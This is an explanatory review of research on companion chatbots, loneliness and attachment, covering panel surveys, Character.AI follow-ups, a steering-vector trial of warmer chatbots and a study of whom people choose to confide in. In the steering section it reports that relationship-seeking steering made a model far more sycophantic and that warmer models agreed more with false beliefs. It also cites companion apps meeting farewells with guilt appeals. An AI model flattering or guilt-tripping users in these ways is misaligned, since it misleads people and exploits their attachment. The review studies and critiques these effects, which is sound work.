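
In an invented example, researchers survey Ruth and another user, Omar, four times, four months apart. The table shows how many times a week they chat and how lonely they are on a scale from 1 to 4.

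| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's chats | 6 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ruth's loneliness | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Omar's chats | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Omar's loneliness | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ruth chats more than Omar and is lonelier in every wave. Any lasting difference between them, such as Ruth living alone, could explain that, so comparing each person with their own average is more informative. Ruth chatted four fewer times than usual in wave 1 and was 0.4 points less lonely than usual in wave 2. She chatted four more times than usual in wave 2 and was 0.4 points lonelier than usual in wave 3. Omar shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Loneliness doesn't seem to lead to more chatting, though, since Ruth was at her loneliest in wave 3 but chatted no more than usual in wave 4.

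A cross-lagged panel model makes these comparisons for everyone at once, using two equations:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × chatbot use last time

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use last time + d × loneliness last time

In the version that removes stable differences between people, each value is a person's distance from their own average. If b is positive, people who chat more than usual tend to be lonelier than usual at the next survey, even allowing for how lonely they were before. If d is positive, lonely spells tend to come before heavier chatting. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and heavier chatting may reinforce each other.

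Comparing people with themselves over time rules out explanations based on factors that stay the same all year, such as personality, but not those based on factors that change, such as a friendship that slowly fades. The method also needs at least three rounds of measurement, because two are not enough to separate someone's usual level from a temporary change.

### Folk and Dunn's four surveys

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested the relationship in both directions with 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. Over 12 months, they asked participants up to four times how often they had recently used chatbots for social purposes. These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of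 loneliness, study finds*.

In one survey, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more for social purposes tended to feel more isolated four months later. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

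Folk told 404 Media that changes in chatbot use seem to have only a small effect on loneliness, and that loneliness affects chatbot use to a similar degree (quoted in the Romanian news article *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, Adevărul).

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn offers a possible explanation for why chatting predicts isolation but not connection. Social connection may be part of a fairly stable self-image, which we wouldn't expect a chatbot to reshape, while feelings of isolation change more easily.

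That is plausible, but measurement error could produce the same pattern. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. If Ruth has felt isolated for weeks but fills in the April survey on a good day, she may rate her isolation as low. Her chatting that spring is then a better guide to her isolation than her rating is. When she gives a high rating in August, the statistical model will attribute some of the rise to the chatting, even though her feelings haven't changed. Broader measures are less prone to this problem because they don't depend on one answer.

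Changing circumstances are the other main worry. The researchers accounted for major life events such as moving house, a break-up or becoming a parent, but these would not capture a slowly worsening depression, which could lead someone to chat more in the spring and feel more isolated by the summer. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since only 979 people answered all four surveys and about 700 answered just one or two. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

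The study is also somewhat reassuring about typical users. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported social use in each wave, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. If chatbots gradually draw people in, the effect was too weak to move the average, although a small group could have become much heavier users while others lost interest.

### Character.AI users after a year

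Folk and Dunn surveyed the general public, most of whom did not use chatbots socially. Another team studied people who already used Character.AI, first in a one-time survey published in *Nature Human Behaviour* and then in a follow-up about a year after they first took part.

In the one-off study, just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for chatting, but half described the chatbots with words like "friend" or "romantic partner", according to PhillyVoice. Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with small offline social networks. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than a one-off survey can support, since people with few friends may chat a lot because they are unhappy.

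*People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives a correlation of −0.47 between well-being and using chatbots mainly for companionship. Only 12% of users were in the companionship group, so a correlation that strong would mean their well-being averaged almost one and a half standard deviations below everyone else's. The figure is more likely to be a regression coefficient, which would imply a much smaller gap.

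Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions*, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. They measured how intensely people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how freely they confided in them. The intensity questionnaire covers time spent, but also whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. They measured well-being by averaging the answers to six questions, including one about loneliness.

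Almost 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website where they were recruited, so the researchers could contact only about 480 people, most of whom answered. The people who returned tended to have used chatbots less intensely and to have had lower well-being at the start than those who did not return.

Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but at least some of that drop probably happened because happier participants left the study.

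To deal with dropout, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction. They first estimated how likely each person was to return, based on their answers in the first survey and how many tasks they had completed on Prolific. They then gave each person a number called the inverse Mills ratio:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here z is the person's predicted tendency to return, φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is the probability of returning. Someone with an 84% chance of returning has a λ of about 0.29, while someone with a 16% chance has a λ of about 1.53. People who returned despite a low predicted chance probably had some unmeasured reason, which may also affect their well-being. Including λ in the later equations is meant to account for this.

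The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to how they are doing. The number of tasks completed on Prolific strongly predicted whether people returned, but it may not meet the second condition, because people who spend many hours filling in surveys at home may also see fewer people.

Of the 439 people who returned to the study, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers scored these 108 as zero for intensity, companionship and confiding, because excluding them would have limited the results to people who liked chatbots enough to continue.

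Giving people who quit a score of zero is reasonable for time spent, but less so for confiding, because that questionnaire asks how easy people find it to open up to a chatbot, and someone who has quit can still find it easy. The paper also describes these people in one place as having left Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots, so some may have moved to a competitor. When the researchers left out the quitters, they found the same overall pattern, with somewhat stronger links between chatbot use and lower well-being.

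Quitting also affects how we should read an apparent shift towards companionship. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described them in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217 over the year. If the same proportion of quitters described them that way at the start, the initial total was about 229 of all 439 people, so companionship use fell slightly. The assumption is reasonable because companionship use at the start did not predict who would quit.

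People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to still use them intensely a year later, and were also more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them. However, how intensely people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being.

Zhang and colleagues instead found an indirect link between intensity at the start and later well-being. People one standard deviation higher in intensity at the start were, on average, 0.42 standard deviations higher at the follow-up. Each standard deviation of intensity at the follow-up was associated with a 0.08 standard deviation lower well-being score, after adjusting for well-being at the start. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.03, which is tiny.

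The second part of that chain compares two answers from the same survey, so it can't show which came first. People whose lives got worse during the year may have turned to chatbots, but the researchers did not test that direction. They simulated how much people might have been chatting between the surveys, and the link with well-being got weaker as the simulated amount came closer to what people had reported at the start. A short-lived effect of chatting could explain this, but so could unhappy people chatting more at the time.

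The researchers propose that chatbots lower well-being by reducing the time users spend with other people. At the follow-up, intense users reported spending less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

Taking in-person time into account weakens the association between intensity of chatbot use and well-being by only about a quarter, from −0.08 to −0.06. This suggests that reduced in-person contact plays a more modest role than in the paper's abstract, according to which it "mainly" explains the links between chatbot use and well-being. The remaining association is no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean that in-person contact explains most of the original one.

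The researchers asked about in-person time only at the follow-up, so we don't know whether it had fallen. A person who started working from home during the year might see fewer people, feel worse and use the chatbot more, all because of the change in work. Even if in-person time had fallen, the cause could be a wider trend. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from 22 studies, in which the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

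### Early signs of problematic use

People's reasons for using chatbots may be a better warning sign of problematic use than how lonely they are or how much they chat. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) tested this in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* by following up with participants in the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues. In August 2024, 149 people completed the trial and rated four motives for using AI: escaping from problems, social contact, entertainment and getting things done. A year later, 114 of them answered questions about problematic use.

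Every motive predicted problematic use. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had reported any wish for escape scored about half a point higher than those who had reported none, and the difference was similar for social contact. Even wanting to get things done predicted slightly higher scores. Severe problems were rare. The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3, so the findings mostly describe differences between people who reported few problems.

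The researchers then looked at what people were using AI for at the follow-up. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, while how often people used it accounted for about 18%. They conclude that a drift towards emotional use is the change to watch for.

That conclusion has two problems. The researchers measured emotional use only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone's use had changed, as they acknowledge. The questionnaire on problematic use also includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so someone who uses AI to manage her feelings will score higher even if she can stop whenever she likes.

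A selection effect could also explain why motives predicted problematic use. Suh and colleagues did not measure problematic use in 2024, so some people may already have had trouble controlling their use when they reported strong motives. In that case, strong motives would reflect an existing problem rather than predict a new one. A general tendency to agree with statements would also raise scores for both motives and problematic use.

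Random assignment at the start gives the follow-up one advantage over the other year-long studies. A year after the trial, problematic use, dependence and motives did not differ significantly between the people told to confide in a chatbot and those who had carried on as normal. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

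The group told to confide in a chatbot reported more loneliness a year later (p = 0.024), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, so it may well be due to chance. It is still worth testing in a larger trial because, if the effect is real, five weeks of chatting must have led to some lasting change in people's habits or relationships.

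The study also found that the proportion of participants reporting a mental health condition rose from 47% to 68%, but neither the amount of AI use nor problematic use was associated with having a condition at the follow-up. A researcher who saw only the rise might have attributed it to chatbots.

### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Researchers led by Yunhao Yuan at Aalto University compared what Replika users wrote on Reddit before and after they started using the app. They also drew on users' own accounts of their experiences, and presented the study at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers.

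Suh and colleagues summarise findings that people often turned to AI companions because they were lonely, but that continued use could deepen their disconnection from others. Briefly's *AI Friends Can Make You Feel More Alone* reports that users of AI companions expressed their emotions more freely, but that their language also contained more expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

Yuan and colleagues call their comparison a quasi-experiment, a design meant to compensate for the lack of random assignment. Such studies often compare users with similar people who never adopted the app. If the share of Replika users' posts that mention loneliness rises from 4% before adoption to 7% after, while the share for similar non-users rises from 4% to 5% over the same months, the extra rise is 2 percentage points. Subtracting the non-users' rise removes the effect of anything that makes everyone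 lonelier, such as winter.

Matching Replika users with other people by their earlier posts doesn't remove the effect of whatever made the users download the app when they did. A man whose wife has just left him may install Replika that week and write about loneliness for months. His earlier posts would match those of a happily married man, so the comparison would attribute the change in his posts to Replika.

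People who start using Replika may also start posting in Reddit communities about it, where loneliness is a normal topic. Their posts would then express more loneliness even if their feelings stayed the same. But studying Reddit posts doesn't require people to remember how they felt months ago or agree to a second survey.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

None of these studies found that using chatbots for company made people less lonely in the long run. Where they found a link between chatbot use and well-being, heavier or more emotional use usually went with lower well-being. Heavier users in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues were also worse off, and loneliness fell slightly when Zhao and colleagues had people stop using AI, which points in the same direction. But unhappy people may choose to chat more, and because most of these studies share this possible bias, they could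 agree and still be wrong.

Two studies disagree about whether earlier chatbot use predicts how people feel later. Folk and Dunn found that it predicted isolation, while Zhang and colleagues found no direct link with well-being. The difference could be due to timing, since an effect that lasts four months might have faded after twelve. The samples also differ. Many of Folk and Dunn's participants did not use chatbots socially, so their study could observe people starting to. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI study had used the platform for at least a month, and nearly half for more than a year, so some of the effect may have occurred before the first survey.

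The evidence on loneliness as a risk factor is also mixed. Folk and Dunn found that isolated people went on to use chatbots more, but Suh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between loneliness at the start and problematic use a year later. Both results could be right if loneliness leads people to try a chatbot but has little to do with whether they can stop. However, the second study is small, and its data are also compatible with a correlation of 0.2.

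Whether chatbots displace human contact may depend on what people use them for. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the other half talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Someone who used a chatbot to work out how to tell her sister that she felt neglected might then phone her sister more often.

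A year is also long enough for the chatbots to change. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's records of model updates, so they could not tell whether users were responding to the same chatbot throughout. If a user became more attached to the chatbot between the surveys, the reason might be that she had spent a year confiding in it, or that the company had released a more engaging version. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know when the chatbot changed and compare users who received the new version with similar users who did not.

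## Does a warmer, relationship-seeking chatbot make people want more of it?

Researchers who run their own chatbot can decide exactly how it changes. Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built versions of one chatbot that differed in how much they acted like a friend. They followed people as they used these versions over a month.

The distinction between liking and wanting comes from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she barely enjoys. Similarly, if a chatbot user enjoyed her chats in January, but by March found them dull and missed them more when she skipped a night, her liking would have fallen while her wanting rose.

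### How a steering vector changes a chatbot

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in dozens of successive layers. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes how to find the pattern for a trait such as flattery by taking the activations recorded when the model is flattering someone and subtracting those recorded when it isn't. Adding the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs makes the model flatter people more.

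Kirk and colleagues trained their vector instead of taking a difference. They had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. The relationship-seeking replies joke, claim feelings and experiences, confide in the user and show a personal interest in them. A training process then searched for a vector that makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely when added and the other more likely when subtracted. The researchers applied it at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta:

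new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is, and the trial used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model is cold and formal at −1, behaves as usual at 0, and is most relationship-seeking at 1.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them more easily. When simulated users made requests such as "act more like a tool", models that had only instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. That test used multipliers of −1.5 and 1.5, stronger than any in the trial, so the participants' chatbots may have been somewhat easier to shift. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed almost as coherent.

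The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) also reports that five models retrained to sound warmer became about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. If people grew attached to the warm chatbot, then, the cause could be its friendliness or its readiness to agree with them. A developer who hoped to keep the friendliness and remove the sycophancy would need to know which.

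### The two studies

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to levels of λ, about 400 to each. They also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 91% of those who started the trial completed it, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

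In a second study, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same chatbots and answered another survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one. People who sign up for a month of daily chats may already like chatbots more than people who sign up for a single session.

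Most of the results compare the two warm levels with the two cold ones, with about 800 people in each group. A simple comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. For the comparison of voice with text in the OpenAI–MIT trial, the difference would have to be 0.22 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

Kirk and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in December 2025. It doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal since, and no other team seems to have repeated the trial.

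The table shows how much the warm versions differed from the cold ones in the main trial. Each outcome is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.4 | <0.001 |
| Likeable | +7.4 | <0.001 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | 0.834 |
| Sad that the week's chats are over | +6.0 | <0.001 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | <0.001 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | 0.033 |
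| Comfortable confiding in it | +2.5 | 0.026 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | <0.001 |
| Sees the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | <0.001 |

### Liking faded, but only slightly

After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues call this fading appeal "habituation."

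Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4. So slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap between them came from people getting used to the cold versions. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end of the month, and someone who rated one 70 on the first day would typically have rated it about 67 on the last.

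Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between warm and cold and stayed stable, which suggests that people were not simply getting tired of rating things.

### Sadness, goodbyes and plans

The main measure of wanting was a single statement that participants rated every Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher on average on this measure, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, this is good evidence that warmth made people sadder when their conversations ended.

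The evidence that wanting grew over time is weaker. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions. The reported coefficients imply roughly 2.4 points with the warm versions and 1.5 with the cold ones, so even people with an aloof chatbot became sadder. Most of the increase came in the final week, when the statement meant something different because the chats were ending for good instead of starting again on Monday. People may have been sadder because they were losing more, even if their attachment had not grown.

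Being sad to stop is also only one part of attachment. People who are attached to someone also turn to them when distressed and, as Dolan adds, use them as a secure base from which to explore. The questions on reliance come closer to measuring whether people turn to the chatbot when distressed, and the effect of warmth on those answers was less than half as large.

Self-reports can be wrong, so the researchers also tested what people did. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers were shutting down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their chatbot and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took a little unpaid time. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress scores averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left at once.

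Participants made this choice before the farewell chat began, so the chatbot had no chance to plead with them, as one on a commercial app might have. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to farewells with tactics such as guilt appeals.

In the goodbye test, however, the comparison the researchers had planned in advance showed no significant difference between warm and cold versions (p = 0.389). People said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a formal chatbot would handle a farewell. In support, they note that 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels. This explanation is plausible, but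 they came up with it after seeing the result.

Some of the goodbyes were probably just polite, since 28% of people in the single-session study said goodbye to a chatbot they had just met. The extra 16 percentage points could mean that attachment builds with use, but they could also come from differences between the people who joined each study.

The remaining measure of wanting is the closest to preference change. Before and after the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in future. After adjustment for first ratings, people who had used the warm versions gave final ratings 5.83 points higher than people who had used the cold ones (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). Talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised final ratings by 7.37 points, whichever chatbot people used.

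Three or four weeks of talking to a friendlier chatbot can shift what people say they want from machines in general. We don't know whether they acted on those preferences. It is easy to state an intention without following through, and few people kept using Replika after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended.

Kirk and colleagues found no such effect of warmth in the single-session study and concluded that repeated use is needed. But they questioned the single-session group a month after its only chat, and the main group on the day of its last chat. A single session might have had an effect that faded before they measured it. They would have had to question both groups after the same delay to separate the effect of repeated use from that of recent use.

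The paper raises the possibility of "self-reinforcing cycles of demand", in which using a warm chatbot makes people want more of the same. Gausen (2025), of the AI Security Institute, was more definite in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk she gave on the day the preprint came out. She said that relationships with AI "lead to self reinforcement loops". The direct evidence for a loop is a correlation between sadness at stopping and intending to seek more AI companionship, but anyone who enjoys talking to machines would score high on both. Nobody in the trial got to choose a second chatbot, so the researchers could not observe whether using a warm one led people to choose another.

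Existing heavy users of AI scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress and 19.9 points higher on intentions than people who had never or rarely used AI. These are differences between kinds of people, so they don't show that heavy use causes attachment. Warmth combined with emotional conversation did not have a detectably stronger effect on heavy users or on any other group. None of the 104 tests for such differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Detecting differences between groups in how strongly they respond usually takes many more people than detecting an average effect, so the trial may have missed some. Based on these data, heavy users seem to get more attached than others to whatever chatbot they are given.

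People who were lonelier or had fewer social ties at the start found the chatbot less engaging than others did, but ended up more inclined to seek AI companionship. This pattern is concerning, though here too the researchers were comparing people who already differed.

### Moderate warmth had the strongest pull

More warmth was not always more appealing. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve with three terms to each outcome:

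predicted score = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For liking and for separation distress, b₁ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative. With invented values of 6, −3 and −3, for example, the predicted score would be 6 points lower than the unsteered model's at λ = −1, about 3.4 lower at −0.5, about 1.9 higher at 0.5 and the same at 1. The curve rises, peaks at a moderately warm level and then falls. Intentions to seek AI companionship also peaked at moderate warmth. With only five doses, the researchers can't say exactly where the peaks are.

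The earlier comparison between warm and cold chatbots understates the effect of the moderately warm version because it averages that version with the warmest one.

Chatbots on the market may already be near that level. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a 10-point scale. The scores rose by almost one point a year, and the median model from 2025 matched the steered Llama at a λ of about 0.27, between the default and the moderately warm version. This is evidence that chatbots have become warmer, but the cause can't be determined from the scores. Developers might have trained for engagement, for politeness, or on data that happened to be friendlier.

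### No better off after a month

Participants' growing attachment to the warm chatbot would be easier to defend if using it had made them happier or less lonely. Kirk and colleagues gave them standard questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, well-being, depression and anxiety before and after the month, then combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score.

Warmth had no significant effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm over a month of short chats. They don't rule out a change in social health as small as the 0.10 change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI.

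The warm versions put people in a better mood right after a chat, by 2.9 points out of 100 compared with the cold ones. Part of that boost wore off over the month.

The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy (p = 0.037). Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group was 0.16 standard deviations better off, and the emotional group was no different. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed opportunity more than a direct harm.

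That reading depends on the comparison that was not randomized. If the people who signed up for the month-long trial would have improved by 0.16 anyway, then political conversation had no effect and emotional conversation cancelled the improvement. We can be confident only in the difference between the two topics.

### What people came to believe about AI

The warm versions also moved participants' views of their chatbot 14.5 points towards "friend", one of the largest effects in the study, but most participants still saw it as more of a tool than a friend.

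At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher on how conscious they seemed. This could partly be an accurate description of their own experience, since their chatbot had been claiming to have feelings all month. Participants also answered separate questions about whether AI actually is conscious, feels emotions, is self-aware and can feel pleased or hurt. Warmth raised those scores too, by 4.9 points, although most people remained sceptical. The single-session group showed no such change, but its members had again gone a month without a chat before answering.

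### Were a quarter of participants becoming dependent?

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting move in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trend lines for each participant, one for liking (daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was) and one for wanting (the Friday rating of sadness). They sorted participants into four profiles by whether each line rose or fell.

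| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% (engagement) | 12.7% (satiation) |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% ("dependency formation") | 19.1% (disengagement) |

A revised version of the paper puts 23.0% of participants in the dependency profile. Either way, that is nearly a quarter, which sounds alarming.

But a share of that size can arise by chance. If nobody's feelings had changed and their ratings had only varied randomly from week to week, each trend would be as likely to go up as down, and about 25% of people would land in each profile. The researchers' method reduces this random variation by pulling each person's trend towards the average, but it still classifies people by direction alone, so someone whose liking falls from 70 to 69 while their sadness rises from 10 to 11 counts as forming a dependency.

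The last Friday's rating makes this worse. Suppose a participant rates her sadness at 30 for three weeks and at 36 on the last Friday, when the chats end for good. A straight line fitted to her four scores rises by 1.8 points a week, close to the average for the whole trial. If her liking fell at all, she is placed in the dependency profile.

The table also shows that liking and wanting mostly moved together. Wanting rose for about 78% of the people whose liking rose, but for only 55% of those whose liking fell.

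Comparing the groups is more informative, because random wobble should affect warm and cold chatbots alike. Kirk and colleagues report this comparison as a number needed to harm, a figure from epidemiology for how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to come to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

If 25 in every 100 people with a warm chatbot had the dependency profile, compared with 20 in every 100 with a cold one, the difference would be 5 percentage points and the number needed to harm would be 20. The first version of the paper reports a number needed to harm of 20, and the revised version reports 23, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. For people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, the first version reports 12 and the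 revised version reports 11, which corresponds to a difference of about 9 points.

These figures are less precise than they look. Judging from its p-value, the 20 in the first version has a 95% interval from about 11 to about 150. The tests were also one-sided, meaning that they counted only evidence of more dependency. That is legitimate when researchers predict the direction, but it halves the p-value. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values in the first version, from 0.012 to 0.024 for warmth, from 0.037 to 0.074 for emotional conversation, and from 0.004 to 0.008 for the two together. The effect of emotional conversation alone would then no longer be significant.

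The researchers also compared how far each person's wanting had diverged from their liking, not just in which direction, and again found a bigger gap with the warm chatbot and with emotional conversation. The groups probably did differ, but the difference is harder to call a harm. The warm versions started 11 points ahead on engagement, so they had more novelty to lose, and a user whose first enthusiasm has cooled may still like her chatbot more than a user of the cold version ever did. Nobody in the trial answered questions about losing control of their use, and everyone chatted for the few minutes a day that the researchers had asked for, yet FAR.AI's page for Gausen's talk credits the research with showing that AI can "create addictive relationships".

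### First impressions overstate the appeal of warmth

Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single sessions exaggerate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later on. The warm version's advantage in engagement over the cold version was 11 points after one chat and 4 points after twenty. This matters for developers because they often train chatbots on people's immediate reactions.

The warm version was ahead throughout, so the developer would not have been wrong about which version people preferred. If the gap had kept narrowing at the same rate, it would have closed after about 12 more sessions. But habituation often levels off, and the trial stopped at four weeks.

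First impressions did prove misleading for conversation topics. Emotional chats started out 2.7 points more engaging than political ones, but that lead shrank by about 0.22 points per session. At that rate, they fell behind in the third week.

Waiting a month to collect the ratings would correct these errors but not another. People liked the moderately warm chatbot best, but it also left them saddest to stop and keenest on AI companionship. A developer who asked only how much they had enjoyed the chat would miss both effects.

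## Do users come to prefer confiding in AI, and is that learning or influence?

Deciding whom to tell about a bad day is more specific than wanting AI companionship in general. Participants in the four-week OpenAI–MIT trial answered a question closer to that decision on the first and last days. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, along with three shorter studies of people choosing between an AI and a stranger.

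### What changed in four weeks

The survey asked whom people would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and they could tick more than one. Shi and colleagues combined the two human answers.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, first day to last | Change in points | Chose a human, first day to last | Change in points |
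|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% to 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% to 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% to 81.6% | −1.5 |

In the personal arm, the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points, a relative increase of more than a third, and the share choosing a human fell by 10.3 points, a relative decrease of about an eighth. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports the point changes as percentages.

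"Preferring AI" is a loose description, because people could tick both a chatbot and a human. In the personal arm, the two shares on the last day add up to 115.5%, so at least 15.5% of people ticked both. At most 27.7% ticked only a chatbot.

Shi and colleagues tested the differences between arms, adjusting for people's first-day preference for AI. Compared with the non-personal arm, the odds of choosing AI on the last day (the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't) were about 3 times as high in the personal arm and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended arm. Both differences were significant. The odds of choosing a human differed significantly from the non-personal arm in the personal arm (p = 0.010) but not in the open-ended arm (p = 0.15). The result for choosing a human is also less robust, because the survey covered seven scenarios and correcting for all seven would raise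 the p-value of 0.010 to about 0.07.

The results from the open-ended arm don't fit well with the abstract's conclusion that preferences shifted "only when conversations turned personal". An automated classifier labelled 9.6% of conversations in the open-ended arm as emotional support, against 43.1% in the personal arm, yet the share choosing AI rose almost as much in the open-ended arm. People may have come to like ChatGPT more partly because they could use it for whatever they wanted.

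This is stronger evidence than the link between heavy use and loneliness because the researchers assigned the topics at random, so someone having a hard month was equally likely to be in any group. The group assigned non-personal topics also used ChatGPT daily and completed the same surveys over the same weeks, so neither the time of year nor taking part in the study explains the difference between the groups.

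The arms already differed on the first day, though, when 31.6% of the personal arm chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal arm. If each arm had 327 people, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one comparison in a thousand. A more likely cause is that most people who enrolled were not included in the analysis, some because they skipped daily tasks or sent too few messages. If people who disliked telling a machine about themselves tended to drop out of the personal arm, those who remained would be unusually open to AI. Adjusting for first-day answers would not remove a difference between the arms in how readily people warmed to AI afterwards.

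Choosing "chatbot" on a survey is also different from confiding in one after a family argument, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track whom people actually turned to. People can become more willing to confide in a chatbot without feeling that they need it. Fang and colleagues did not find, in either version of their paper, that personal topics made people more dependent.

### Two routes to the same answer

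A survey that asks only whether people would rather confide in a human or a chatbot can't show why their answers change. Suppose Ruth ticks "human" in January and "chatbot" in March. She may have assumed that a chatbot would answer her with slogans, and since found that it asks sensible questions. In that case she has learned something about chatbots, and what she wants from a listener is the same as before. Alternatively, she may have got used to a listener that never interrupts and now find her sister's interruptions hard to bear, in which case what she wants has changed.

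Shi and colleagues' shorter studies suggest how researchers could separate the two. In these studies, 1,894 people chose between an AI and a stranger, and rated both on how supportive, non-judgmental, useful for advice and confidential they would be. The researchers then fitted an equation to the choices:

log odds of choosing the human = constant + 1.18 × support + 0.81 × non-judgment + 0.34 × advice + 0.30 × confidentiality

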